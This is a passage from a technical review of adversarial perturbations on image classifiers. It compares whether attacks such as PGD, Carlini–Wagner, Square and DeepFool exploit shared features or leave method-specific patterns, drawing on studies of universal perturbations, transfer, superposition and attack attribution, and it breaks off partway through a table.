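But the comparison is narrow. Three attacks give only three pairs, and all the attacks were untargeted, so all were meant to weaken the same class. The similarities also cover only the pixels inside the object's outline, where the masking effect should produce the most agreement. Most importantly, the high figures are for averages over hundreds of models. An attack on a single model produces a perturbation of the kind in the first row, and most of its content is specific to the attack, the model or the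 run.

BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool also all follow input gradients. Averaging over 270 models might make their perturbations similar just because each then approximates the models' average gradient. Menn and colleagues addressed this with two attacks that use no gradients, Square and One-pixel. They started the Square attack from a blank perturbation instead of its usual stripes so that the stripes wouldn't affect the result. The One-pixel attack searches for a few pixels to change, in this case three.

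These attacks needed far more computation. The Square attack took about 27,000 perturbations for each of 40 photographs, and the One-pixel attack took about 80 hours of processing for each of ten. Both produced averaged perturbations in which the object was visible as a negative. This makes it less likely that the shared features arise only from following gradients, but the evidence is visual, with no cosine similarities to measure how closely these attacks agree with the other three.

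The results on smaller images were also less uniform. On MNIST, VGG-style networks identified the digit from 46% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbations made for one model and from 44% of the averaged ones, so averaging did not make the digit easier to recognize. Some averages also contained the shapes of other digits. A BIM average for a 1 contained a blurred 4, while a Carlini–Wagner average contained a clear 7. Two untargeted attacks can weaken the same digit but push the image towards different digits.

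### Directions that work for most images

Geometric studies support this view in a different way. They treat a perturbation as a direction in the space of all possible images and test whether the directions that cause errors for different images or models have anything in common.

The best-known evidence that different attacks change the same features comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most images. To find one, they started with a blank pattern and went through 10,000 training images. Whenever the pattern failed to fool the network on an image, they used DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would, added it to the pattern, and cut the total back to the size limit.

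With an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of new images, depending on the network. They also transferred to other networks. The pattern made for VGG-19, for example, changed the labels of more than 53% of images on each of the five others.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained this by proposing that the harmful directions for different images lie mostly in a small subspace. They collected the smallest perturbation they could find for each of many images and scaled the perturbations to the same length. They then computed the singular vectors of this collection, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the collection they account for.

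ImageNet inputs have roughly 150,000 dimensions, but a random perturbation built from just the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images. A random perturbation of the same length from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the universal perturbation fooled it on 85%.

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when perturbations within a subspace should be able to fool a two-class model. The model's gradients must have a large enough component inside the subspace, because moving at right angles to the gradient changes the score very little at first. A random subspace with $k$ of the $d$ dimensions captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the gradient's length, or under 3% for 100 dimensions out of 150,000. A subspace built from the main directions of the gradients captures much more. The attack is also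 easier if the images have a small margin, which is the model's output divided by the length of its gradient.

This theory explains why attacks that follow gradients would end up in the same subspace, but not why they would find the same direction within it. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their training images and ran the algorithm again, they got universal perturbations that looked similar in style but had cosine similarities of at most 0.1. Two random directions in a 100-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.1. One algorithm can therefore find many different universal perturbations for the same network.

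Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations by looking for the pattern that most disturbs the output of one hidden layer, without using the decision boundary. A pattern computed from only 64 images fooled VGG-19 on 60% of a 50,000-image test set.

Several of the patterns looked like images that strongly activate edge detectors in another network, and they also transferred to other networks. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that most image networks learn to detect edges, so adding false edges is likely to disrupt them all. If so, the two algorithms may exploit some of the same low-level features, but their success on the same networks isn't enough to establish that.

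### Directions that work for several models

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular directions fool both of two models. To a first approximation, a perturbation of a given length raises the loss enough to fool a model if its cosine similarity with the loss gradient is at least some value $\alpha$. The squares of the gradient's cosines with a set of perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of those directions can reach this threshold, which is 44 if $\alpha = 0.15$.

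Using this idea on MNIST, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled one fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15.18 perturbations on the first and 2.24 on the second.

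These results support the idea of shared weaknesses, but different attacks can still produce very different perturbations. If 44 perpendicular perturbations all fool the same network on the same image, two attacks can both succeed inside the shared subspace even when their perturbations have a cosine similarity of zero.

The choice of attack also affected how much the models appeared to share. Tramèr and colleagues tried a method that searches only the region around an image where the network is exactly linear. It found an average of 2.58 perpendicular directions on the first fully connected network, of which only 0.45 transferred. A single perturbation from this method fooled the second network 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack. Some of the gap may arise because the method can find smaller perturbations, and a perturbation that barely crosses one model's boundary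 can easily fall short of another's.

Some harmful directions can be computed from the data alone. Tramèr and colleagues took handwritten 3s and 7s and moved each image in the direction from the average of its own class to the average of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a deep network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. Some of the perturbed images showed a faint digit, much as in the generation effect. This result strongly supports the common-features view on simple data, since quite different models depended on the same difference between the classes.

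They also built a case where two models rely on different features. On the original 3s and 7s, perturbations transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels so that the pair had opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A quadratic model can detect this difference by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't. Both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Whether attacks on different models converge therefore depends on what the models have learned, which can differ even when both are highly accurate on the same task.

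The counts of shared dimensions may not apply to larger images. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists overlapping subspaces as one of several explanations for transfer. It notes that another explanation, that different models have similar weights, may hold only for small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### From shared directions to agreement between attacks

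None of these shared directions shows that different attacks agree. A direction can work for many images or many models even if different algorithms produce different directions for the same image and model. Testing whether attacks agree requires studies that vary the algorithm.

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) developed a defence against transferred perturbations by training models on PGD perturbations made for three or four publicly available networks. They then tested each model against 264 combinations of 11 attack algorithms and 24 public networks, nearly all of which had not been used in its training. Accuracy was lower against the worst new combination than against those used in training, but only by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.8 on CIFAR-100 and 7.6 on ImageNet.

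Sitawarin and colleagues infer that the 264 combinations may be much more similar than researchers had expected, and suspect that the perturbations lie in a low-dimensional space. The choice of public networks to train against mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Leaving out the network trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations reduced accuracy under attack by 28.5%, and leaving out the one trained to resist corrupted images reduced it by 31.7%. This fits the view that a perturbation mostly reflects the features of the model it was made for.

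All 11 algorithms follow gradients, though, and several are elaborations of PGD, so a defence trained on PGD had a good chance of working against them. PGD also still reduced the defended models' accuracy to 0% when it had access to their weights. The models had learned to resist perturbations that transfer from other networks, but many other perturbations could still fool them.

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, collected FGSM perturbations for MNIST digits and computed their singular vectors. A random perturbation built from the first five vectors fooled an ordinary network on 36% of images, compared with 1.7% for an adversarially trained network.

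They conclude that the perturbations for different images no longer share directions after adversarial training. The drop from 36% to 1.7% isn't enough to establish this, because adversarial training makes a network resistant to most perturbations of that size, whatever their direction. The singular values, which measure how much of the perturbations each direction accounts for, are better evidence. They fell off more slowly in the adversarially trained network, so the perturbations were spread over more directions.

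In a small case from the same study, two attacks gave similar results. Gupta and colleagues removed a network's activation functions to make it linear, then built one perturbation per class directly from its weights. Although built without any images, these perturbations pointed in nearly the same directions on the ordinary MNIST network as the leading singular vectors of the FGSM perturbations. Agreement is about as easy to get here as it can be, because both methods treat the network as linear.

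Sitawarin and colleagues compared perturbations for the same CIFAR-10 image across attack algorithms and source networks. The average cosine similarity was highest among perturbations made for adversarially trained networks, at 0.23 for those trained on ℓ∞ perturbations and 0.24 for those trained on ℓ2 perturbations. Perturbations made for ordinary networks were less alike, which at first seems to contradict the result on adversarial training.

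The two findings are compatible because Gupta and colleagues looked for directions shared by different images, while Sitawarin and colleagues looked for directions shared by different attacks and models on one image. Menn and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes noise from a network's gradients and makes the features in them more complete. If so, different attacks on an adversarially trained network would change a picture of a shark in more similar ways, with perturbations that follow the shark's shape, but those perturbations would work less well on a picture of a teapot. This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers tested it directly.

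### Superposition and the best direction of attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive the harmful directions from how a model stores its features. It starts from the idea that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its internal activations. Networks often have to represent more features than that space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, meaning that strengthening one feature also changes the values the network computes for others.

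They first studied a small linear network. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers $h = W_e x$ and computes the score of class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. A perturbation $\delta$ therefore changes the gap between the scores of a rival class $k$ and the correct class $j$ by $(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e \delta$. For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when

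$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j).$$

The best direction depends only on the arrangement of the features and the two classes involved, whatever algorithm the attacker uses.

In one example, three classes share two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$, class 2 has $(0, 1)$, and each class has a single input value. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attack should lower the first input and raise the second by equal amounts. The right change to the third input depends on where the network has put class 3. If class 3 lies at $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, halfway between the other two, the third input should stay the same. If it lies at $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the attack should lower the third input by even more than the first. That decrease would make no sense to someone who knew only what the inputs meant, but it follows from how the network arranges the classes.

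The perturbations PGD found were close to the predicted directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97 when the network compressed 6 classes into 2 dimensions and 0.92 when it compressed 90 classes into 30. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, so that the features could all be perpendicular, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The account also predicts that perturbations should transfer between networks whose features have the same arrangement, apart from a rotation, because those networks have the same best directions of attack. Stevinson and colleagues controlled the arrangement through correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of perturbations transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred.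 When a single pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. In this setting, at least, shared features lead to shared perturbations, and the structure of the data determines how much the features are shared.

The account explains less about ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer into vision transformers, a type of image network, and predicted how PGD perturbations would affect the classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions but 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened from 20 dimensions to 100.

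Strong weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 in CIFAR-10 models without a narrow layer, apparently by reducing the number of dimensions the networks used. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a model vulnerable, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks.

The most direct test of whether the arrangement of features makes attacks agree was a comparison of different kinds of attack with the predicted direction in the small network. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the average cosine similarity to that direction was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA (which estimates the gradient by trying small changes to the input), and 0.55 for the Square attack.

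The perturbations from all three attacks tended towards the same direction, but the less an attack relied on gradients, the less closely its perturbations aligned with that direction. If those averages held for a single image, the cosine similarity between the PGD and Square perturbations would be between 0.33 and 0.74. The choice of attack makes a considerable difference to the perturbation even where theory gives one best direction and the network is simple enough for that direction to be calculated.

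## The view that a perturbation depends on the method that made it

The attacks on Stevinson and colleagues' small network differed because some came closer than others to the best direction. But even perfect attacks can produce different perturbations, because the best perturbation depends on how the attacker measures size, and when several are equally good, the search algorithm determines which one the attacker gets. On this view, a perturbation reflects both the method that made it and the weaknesses of the model it fools.

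### Three best perturbations for one linear model

Take a linear model that computes the score $w \cdot x$ from four input values, with weights $w = (3, -2, 1, 1)$. An attacker wants to raise the score by 2.1 with the smallest possible change. (To lower it, reverse every sign.)

Under ℓ∞, the best perturbation changes every value by the same amount, each in the direction of its weight's sign, as in FGSM. Under ℓ2, it is proportional to the weights, as in DeepFool. Under ℓ1, it changes only the value with the largest weight, because a change of a given size uses the same amount of the perturbation budget whichever value it is applied to.

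| Best under | Perturbation | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | ℓ1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| ℓ2 | (0.42, −0.28, 0.14, 0.14) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| ℓ1 | (0.7, 0, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

All three perturbations raise the score by exactly 2.1, and each is the smallest of the three in its own norm. Their cosine similarities are 0.90 between ℓ∞ and ℓ2, 0.77 between ℓ1 and ℓ2, and 0.50 between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

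The 0.50 has nothing to do with the particular weights. The ℓ∞ perturbation has $d$ entries of the same size $a$, so its Euclidean length is $a\sqrt{d}$. The ℓ1 perturbation has a single entry of size $b$, so its length is $b$. The two overlap only in that entry, which gives

$$\cos = \frac{ab}{a\sqrt{d} \cdot b} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

provided that no weight is zero and one weight is larger than the rest. With four inputs this is 0.5, but with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is about 0.018. Judged by cosine similarity alone, the two perturbations look as unrelated as random ones, though both are optimal attacks on the same model. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations stay much closer. If the weights follow a bell curve, their cosine similarity is about 0.80 however many inputs there are.

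The example ignores the limits on pixel values. With them, the ℓ1 attack might push the first value to its limit and have to use the rest of its budget on the second, but its perturbation would still be sparse.

In this example, the three attacks still lead to the same conclusion about what the model relies on. All of them raise the first value, which has the largest weight, and none moves any value the wrong way. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) gives a case in which the attacks exploit different features. A classifier can read the label either from one strong input value, which is usually right, or from the sum of many weak values that each lean slightly towards the right answer. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 1 can cancel the strong value, but an ℓ∞ attacker with a small budget can't move it far enough. An ℓ1 attacker needs a budget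 that grows with $\sqrt{d}$ to overturn the sum of the weak values, but an ℓ∞ attacker can overturn it by shifting them all at once by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, averaged over the two attackers, no classifier does better in this case than one that always gives the same answer.

Perturbations for trained models also differ by norm. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), Croce and Hein ran PGD under each norm and counted how many of the perturbations also fitted the budget for another norm. None of the ℓ∞ perturbations fitted the ℓ1 budget, and vice versa. The largest overlap was for one model, where 7.4% of the ℓ1 perturbations also fitted the ℓ2 budget. Larger budgets would have produced more overlap.

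### Changing the loss or the solver

The norm is part of the threat model, so it may be unsurprising that changing it changes the answer. The view is more interesting if perturbations also differ when the norm stays the same. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this by varying the norm, the loss and the search algorithm, or solver, and measuring how sparse the perturbations were. Their measure was

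$$\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2},$$

which equals 1 when a single value changes and $\sqrt{d}$ when every value changes by the same amount. In the linear example it is 1 for the ℓ1 perturbation, 1.81 for the ℓ2 one and 2 for the ℓ∞ one.

For the fixed-budget problem, they compared APGD with PWCF, a general-purpose optimisation solver they had adapted to attack neural networks. They ran each with cross-entropy and with the margin loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. For the minimum-norm problem, they compared PWCF with FAB, an attack that repeatedly replaces the decision boundary with a linear approximation, as DeepFool does. They used 500 photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

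As in the linear example, perturbations were sparsest under ℓ1 and densest under ℓ∞. The loss also made a difference, more for PWCF than for APGD. On a photograph of a fish, PWCF's ℓ2 perturbation had more values near zero with the margin loss than with cross-entropy. *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, the workshop version of the study by Liang and colleagues, shows the same fish under ℓ1, where cross-entropy gave more values near zero, so neither loss was consistently sparser on this image.

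The solver mattered even with the norm and loss fixed, since PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than those of APGD or FAB. Liang and colleagues present these results as histograms without averages, so it is hard to say how large the differences are. The comparison could also easily miss differences between solvers, because two perturbations that change entirely different pixels can have the same sparsity.

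### Why the solver gets to choose

A solver can affect the result only if there is more than one good solution. Liang and colleagues point out that there are usually many, because a typical budget is larger than the attack needs. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, PWCF found errors within an ℓ1 distance of 7.29 for half of 88 images, while the usual ℓ1 budget is 12. The attacker can then use any point between the decision boundary and the edge of the budget.

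In the linear example, the perturbation an attack finds depends on how it changes the values. Suppose the model makes an error once its score rises by 2.1, and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.5. An attack that changes all the values together in small equal steps crosses the boundary at $(0.3, -0.3, 0.3, 0.3)$. An attack that changes one value at a time, starting with the largest weight, crosses it at $(0.5, -0.3, 0, 0)$. Both perturbations stay within the budget and cause the same error. If the loss records only whether the model is wrong, both have the highest possible loss, and nothing in the problem favours either one.

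Cross-entropy narrows the choice of perturbation because it keeps rising beyond the decision boundary. In a two-class linear model with nonzero weights, it leaves a single best ℓ∞ perturbation. But Mądry and colleagues found, by restarting their attack, that the loss in deep networks has many peaks of similar height, so the starting point and step rule can still determine where an attack ends. Minimum-norm attacks can also have several best solutions, but all are the same size. Liang and colleagues therefore consider the smallest perturbation size a more reliable measure of robustness than accuracy at a fixed budget.

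This variety affects how robust a model appears. When Liang and colleagues counted an attack on an image as successful if either APGD or PWCF fooled the model, robust accuracy was lower than with either solver alone, under all three norms. The solvers therefore succeeded on partly different images, as well as producing different patterns.

An attack with a new threat model may still produce perturbations similar to those from existing attacks. Perceptual attacks limit the change in a network's internal activations instead of the change in pixel values. Liang and colleagues found that the perturbations from one such attack were about as sparse as APGD's ℓ2 perturbations. When they measured the change in activations with ℓ1 instead of ℓ2, the sparsity changed. The norm used in the perceptual distance seems to have affected these perturbations more than the switch from pixels to activations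 did.

### Identifying the attack

If each method leaves its own pattern, a classifier should be able to identify the attack from the perturbation. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, tested this with FGSM, PGD under ℓ∞, PGD under ℓ2, the Square attack under ℓ∞, and a universal patch, which covers part of the image with a conspicuous pattern. All the attacks targeted the same ResNet50 on images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They ran each of the first four attacks at four budgets, which gave 17 classes including the patch. They then trained a second ResNet50, using only the successful perturbations, to identify which of the 17 classes each one belonged to.

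The second network was right on 99.4% of perturbations of images it hadn't seen in training, compared with about 6% for guessing. PGD and Square, for example, therefore produce distinguishable perturbations even when they have the same budget and target.

Recognising size must account for some of the 99.4% accuracy, because budgets define most of the classes, but it can't account for all of it. FGSM, ℓ∞ PGD and Square used the same four budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255. A classifier that could read only the norm and budget, even perfectly, would have to guess among three attacks for 12 of the 17 classes. With equally common classes, it would be right about 53% of the time. The other 46 points must come from something that differs between algorithms at the same budget.

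The difference between FGSM and PGD perturbations could still be superficial. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly the budget, while PGD took 250 steps of a hundredth of the budget and could leave many values changed by less than the full budget. A network could distinguish the two using only a histogram of the sizes of these changes, without learning anything about which parts of the picture they affected.

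Nicholson and Emanuele looked for such shortcuts by plotting two measures of image quality for the perturbed images. They saw no obvious clusters by attack, but they say this doesn't rule out the explanation. Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, had earlier tried to control for perturbation size by grouping perturbed images by amount of change, but the attacks were spread too unevenly across the groups for the researchers to draw a conclusion.

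Dotter and colleagues' other results on size are puzzling. On MNIST, their classifiers distinguished ℓ∞ FGSM from DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner at least 99% of the time, but did no better than chance at distinguishing FGSM budgets of 0.03, 0.1 and 0.2. The classifiers may have recognised algorithms without using size, but a problem in training seems at least as likely, because a sevenfold difference in size should be easy to see on the plain background of an MNIST digit.

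*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence because it put several budgets into each class. The PGD and ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner classes both mixed ℓ∞ budgets of 4, 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale, so the network could not use the budget to distinguish these attacks. Given the CIFAR-10 image together with its perturbation, the network recognised 99.9% of the PGD examples and 71.6% of the ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner ones. Its overall accuracy across six classes was 94.2%, but one of those classes was unperturbed images, which are easy to identify because their perturbation is blank.

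### When only the image is available

A defender who receives a perturbed image usually doesn't have the original to subtract from it. Nicholson and Emanuele found that accuracy is much lower without the original, as did Souri and colleagues. Accuracy partly recovers if the perturbation is estimated first. Nicholson and Emanuele's best method was to compress the perturbed image as a JPEG, which tends to remove faint detail, and subtract the result from the perturbed image. Souri and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the clean image, as did Ambati, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) in *PRAT*, which tested 13 attacks on ImageNet.

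| | Classes | Image only | Estimated perturbation | True perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele, ImageNet subset | 17 | 54.8% | 85.1% | 99.4% |
| Souri and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 57.5% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| Souri and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 6 | 59.4% | 85.5% | 95.7% |
| Ambati and colleagues, ImageNet | 13 | 73.2% | 80.1% | not reported |

The drop in accuracy is probably due more to the faintness of the perturbations than to any similarity between them. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four smaller ℓ2 PGD budgets, accuracy with JPEG estimates fell from 85.1% to 72.1%, but accuracy with the true perturbations was still 97.2%. Ambati and colleagues recognised FGSM in 74.9% of cases at a budget of 2 and 94.5% at a budget of 16.

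Ambati and colleagues' network often confused DeepFool, NewtonFool (another gradient attack) and Carlini–Wagner, which all produce very small perturbations. These attacks might converge, or their patterns might be too faint to recover from the image. On CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues' network recognised 99.9% of DeepFool and 98.6% of ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner examples when given the true perturbations, which favours the second explanation. But on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it recognised only 64.0% of the DeepFool examples, so the attacks might still produce somewhat similar perturbations.

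The average of 80.1% also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Ambati and colleagues' 13 attacks include blurring, reduced contrast and salt-and-pepper noise, which are easy to recognise and have little in common with gradient attacks.

Their classifier learned patterns that carry over between target models. After training only on perturbations made for ResNet50, it identified the attack behind 75.4% of new perturbations for that network, 73.6% for DenseNet121 and 69.8% for InceptionV3. But perturbations also vary with the target model. Dotter and colleagues could tell which of three networks a CIFAR-10 perturbation was made for in 50% to 83% of cases, depending on the attack, compared with 33% for guessing.

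The patterns carry over less well to new attacks. When Ambati and colleagues tested their method on attacks left out of training, it assigned them to the correct one of three broad families only 57.2% of the time. A classifier can recognise the patterns specific to PGD and to Square without having learned what gradient attacks have in common.

### Where the patterns come from

Comparing whole attacks can't show which part of an algorithm leaves the pattern, because PGD and Carlini–Wagner differ in their losses, starting points, step rules and stopping rules. *Uncovering Distortion Differences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gets closer to an answer by changing one part of the ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner attack at a time. One variant estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of using the true gradient. The other starts from a noise image that the model already misclassifies instead of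 from the original photograph.

Given only a perturbed CIFAR-10 image, a classifier identified with 96.0% accuracy which of three versions of the attack had produced it. The classifier was trained on images that all three versions had successfully attacked. The versions used the same norm, loss and target model, so a new starting point or a less accurate gradient was enough to make their perturbations distinguishable.

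A similar comparison isolated the effect of how an attack updates pixels. ZOO, an attack that needs only the model's output scores, minimises the same quantity as a version of Carlini–Wagner that uses estimated gradients, but it updates a few pixel values at a time instead of all at once. A classifier distinguished the two attacks with 97.6% accuracy. ZOO's perturbations consisted of scattered bright pixels.

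These are the best-controlled comparisons for the view that the method matters, though Wang and colleagues didn't match the sizes of the perturbations. The estimated-gradient version made larger changes than the original attack because it converged less well, which may have helped the classifier. The result still supports the view, since the extra size came from the method, but it doesn't show that the attacks changed different parts of the picture.

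Wang and colleagues separately measured where the changes fell by drawing a box around the object in each photograph. On a picture of a horse, 96.4% of the Carlini–Wagner perturbation lay inside the box, compared with 69.3% for ZOO and 79.5% for the Boundary attack. The Boundary attack uses only the model's predicted labels and takes random steps along the decision boundary to get closer to the original image. In a sample of 50 photographs, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were again the most concentrated on the object. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's accurate gradients and to its starting from the original image, which leaves it no background noise to remove.

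Access to the gradient doesn't always concentrate a perturbation on the object. One comparison under ℓ∞ measured how many of the largest 10% of changes in each perturbation were inside the box around the object. On average, 50.4% were inside it for PGD, compared with 60.4% for HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's predicted labels. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a background pixel with a tiny gradient gets as big a step as an important pixel on the object.

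Other patterns are side effects of the attack procedure. PGD's pixel changes took only a few discrete sizes because its steps have a fixed length, while HopSkipJump's followed a smooth, bell-shaped distribution. The Square attack left vertical stripes from its starting pattern, partly covered by the squares it added later.

### Whether the patterns matter to the model

A detectable pattern shows that two perturbations differ, but not that the difference causes the model's error. If an attacker added 0.001 to the top-left pixel of every PGD perturbation, a classifier trained on perturbations could learn to identify that attacker's perfectly, but the change would almost never affect the model's errors. The discrete step sizes in PGD's perturbations could well be a pattern of this kind.

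One of Nicholson and Emanuele's checks suggests that attacks with very different patterns can have similar effects. They worried that their network might be recognising which wrong class each attack favoured, so they compared the wrong labels produced by ℓ∞ PGD and Square, whose perturbations were almost perfectly distinguishable. The distributions of wrong labels were similar for every class and budget. For example, photographs of a tench, a fish, were most often misclassified as the same class under both attacks. The errors were probably similar because the model's decision boundaries determine which wrong class is easiest to reach.

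The sign-only test by Menn and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It gave every pixel a change of 0.02, which removed any pattern in the sizes of the changes. The single-model perturbations from all three attacks still fooled ResNet-50 on most images, despite their low cosine similarities. However, the test is confounded because some of the perturbations probably became much larger than the originals. It also doesn't show whether patterns in the signs matter.

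Souri and colleagues make the most direct case that different attacks affect the model differently. They measured how sensitive the loss on a perturbed image is to the weights of each filter, a small pattern detector inside the network, and compared this sensitivity with its usual value for that filter. For PGD, ℓ2 Carlini–Wagner and patch perturbations, the sensitivity was unusual mostly in the final layers. For DeepFool it was unusual in the earlier layers, and for ℓ∞ Carlini–Wagner in almost all layers. The results were consistent across datasets and networks.

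The profiles of how much the loss depends on each weight may differ between attacks partly because some attacks raise the loss further than others. DeepFool stops just past the decision boundary, where the loss is moderate, while PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as it runs. The loss's dependence on each weight is likely to change as the loss rises. This would be a simpler explanation than the paper's conclusion that attacks affect models in qualitatively different ways. Comparing attacks at equal loss, or stopping PGD as soon as the label changes, would help to settle the question.

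For attacks that use different norms, some theory connects the perturbation's pattern to the damage it does. In *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove that on a simple task, different types of perturbation follow different distributions, so a classifier can distinguish them. Their defence identifies the type, then passes the image to a model trained to resist that type. An attacker must fool both the classifier and the model, and Maini and colleagues show that doing better against one means doing worse against the other. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the defence did over 5% better than earlier ones against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks combined.

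If hiding a pattern makes an attack weaker, the pattern contributes to the attack's strength. But this result is about types of perturbation such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which can be almost perpendicular, as the linear example shows. It doesn't show whether PGD would be any weaker if an attacker disguised PGD's perturbations as those of another ℓ∞ attack.

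## What counts as a similar perturbation

Whether two perturbations count as similar depends on the measure. Researchers mainly compare their direction (usually with cosine similarity), how much they increase the loss, what people can see in them, and their effect on models, including which wrong label results and whether other models make errors too. Restarts of PGD on Mądry and colleagues' networks, for example, reached almost the same loss in nearly perpendicular directions. Nicholson and Emanuele's network could distinguish PGD perturbations from Square ones almost perfectly, although the two attacks produced similar distributions of wrong labels.

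### How far a cosine is from chance

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the typical magnitude is about 0.0026. The lowest average cosine that Menn and colleagues measured between two attacks on one model was 0.13, about 50 times as large. They compared only the pixels inside the object's outline, roughly 45% of the image, but this raises the typical value for random directions only to about 0.004.

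Even a cosine similarity of 0.13 is therefore far above chance, but most of each perturbation is not shared. If two perturbations of equal length each consist of a common part and an unrelated remainder, their cosine similarity equals the common part's share of the squared length. At the single-model values of 0.13 to 0.31, the remainder makes up 69% to 87% of each perturbation's squared length.

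The chance level also applies only if every pixel value varies independently. A perturbation made of uniform 8-by-8 blocks has 1/64 as many free values, so its chance level is eight times as high, at about 0.02. Two perturbations that both darken the image slightly have a positive cosine similarity even if they have no shapes in common. Comparing one attack's perturbation for a shark with another attack's perturbation for a teapot could give a more realistic baseline.

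### What averaging over models should do

When Menn and colleagues averaged perturbations over 270 models, the similarity between attacks rose to 0.40–0.58. A simple mathematical model, original to this report, helps to interpret this rise. *Adversarial Example Decomposition* (2018) uses a related idea, dividing a perturbation into parts that depend on the model's architecture, the data and noise. Comparing attacks also requires a part that depends on the attack.

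For a given image, write the perturbation that attack $a$ finds for model $i$ as

$$\delta_{a,i} = c + m_i + s_a + n_{a,i},$$

where $c$ is common to all attacks and models, $m_i$ is due to the model, $s_a$ is due to the attack and $n_{a,i}$ is noise. Suppose that the parts are perpendicular to one another and that their squared lengths, $C$, $M$, $S$ and $N$, add up to 1. Two attacks on the same model share $c$ and $m_i$, so their cosine similarity is $C + M$. Averaging over $K$ independent models leaves $c$ and $s_a$ unchanged but divides the squared lengths of the other two parts by $K$. The similarity between the two attacks' averages is then

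$$\cos = \frac{C + M/K}{C + S + (M+N)/K}.$$

Take a single-model similarity of 0.2 and no attack-specific part, so $S = 0$. If the similarity is common to all models, averaging over 270 of them should raise it to about 0.985. If it is specific to each model, it should stay at 0.2. The observed 0.40–0.58 lies between these values, and at least two different mixtures would produce a value of 0.5:

| Assumed source of the similarity | One model | Average of 270 models | With ten noisy copies per model | Same attack, separate halves of the models |
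|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all models, no attack part | 0.20 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
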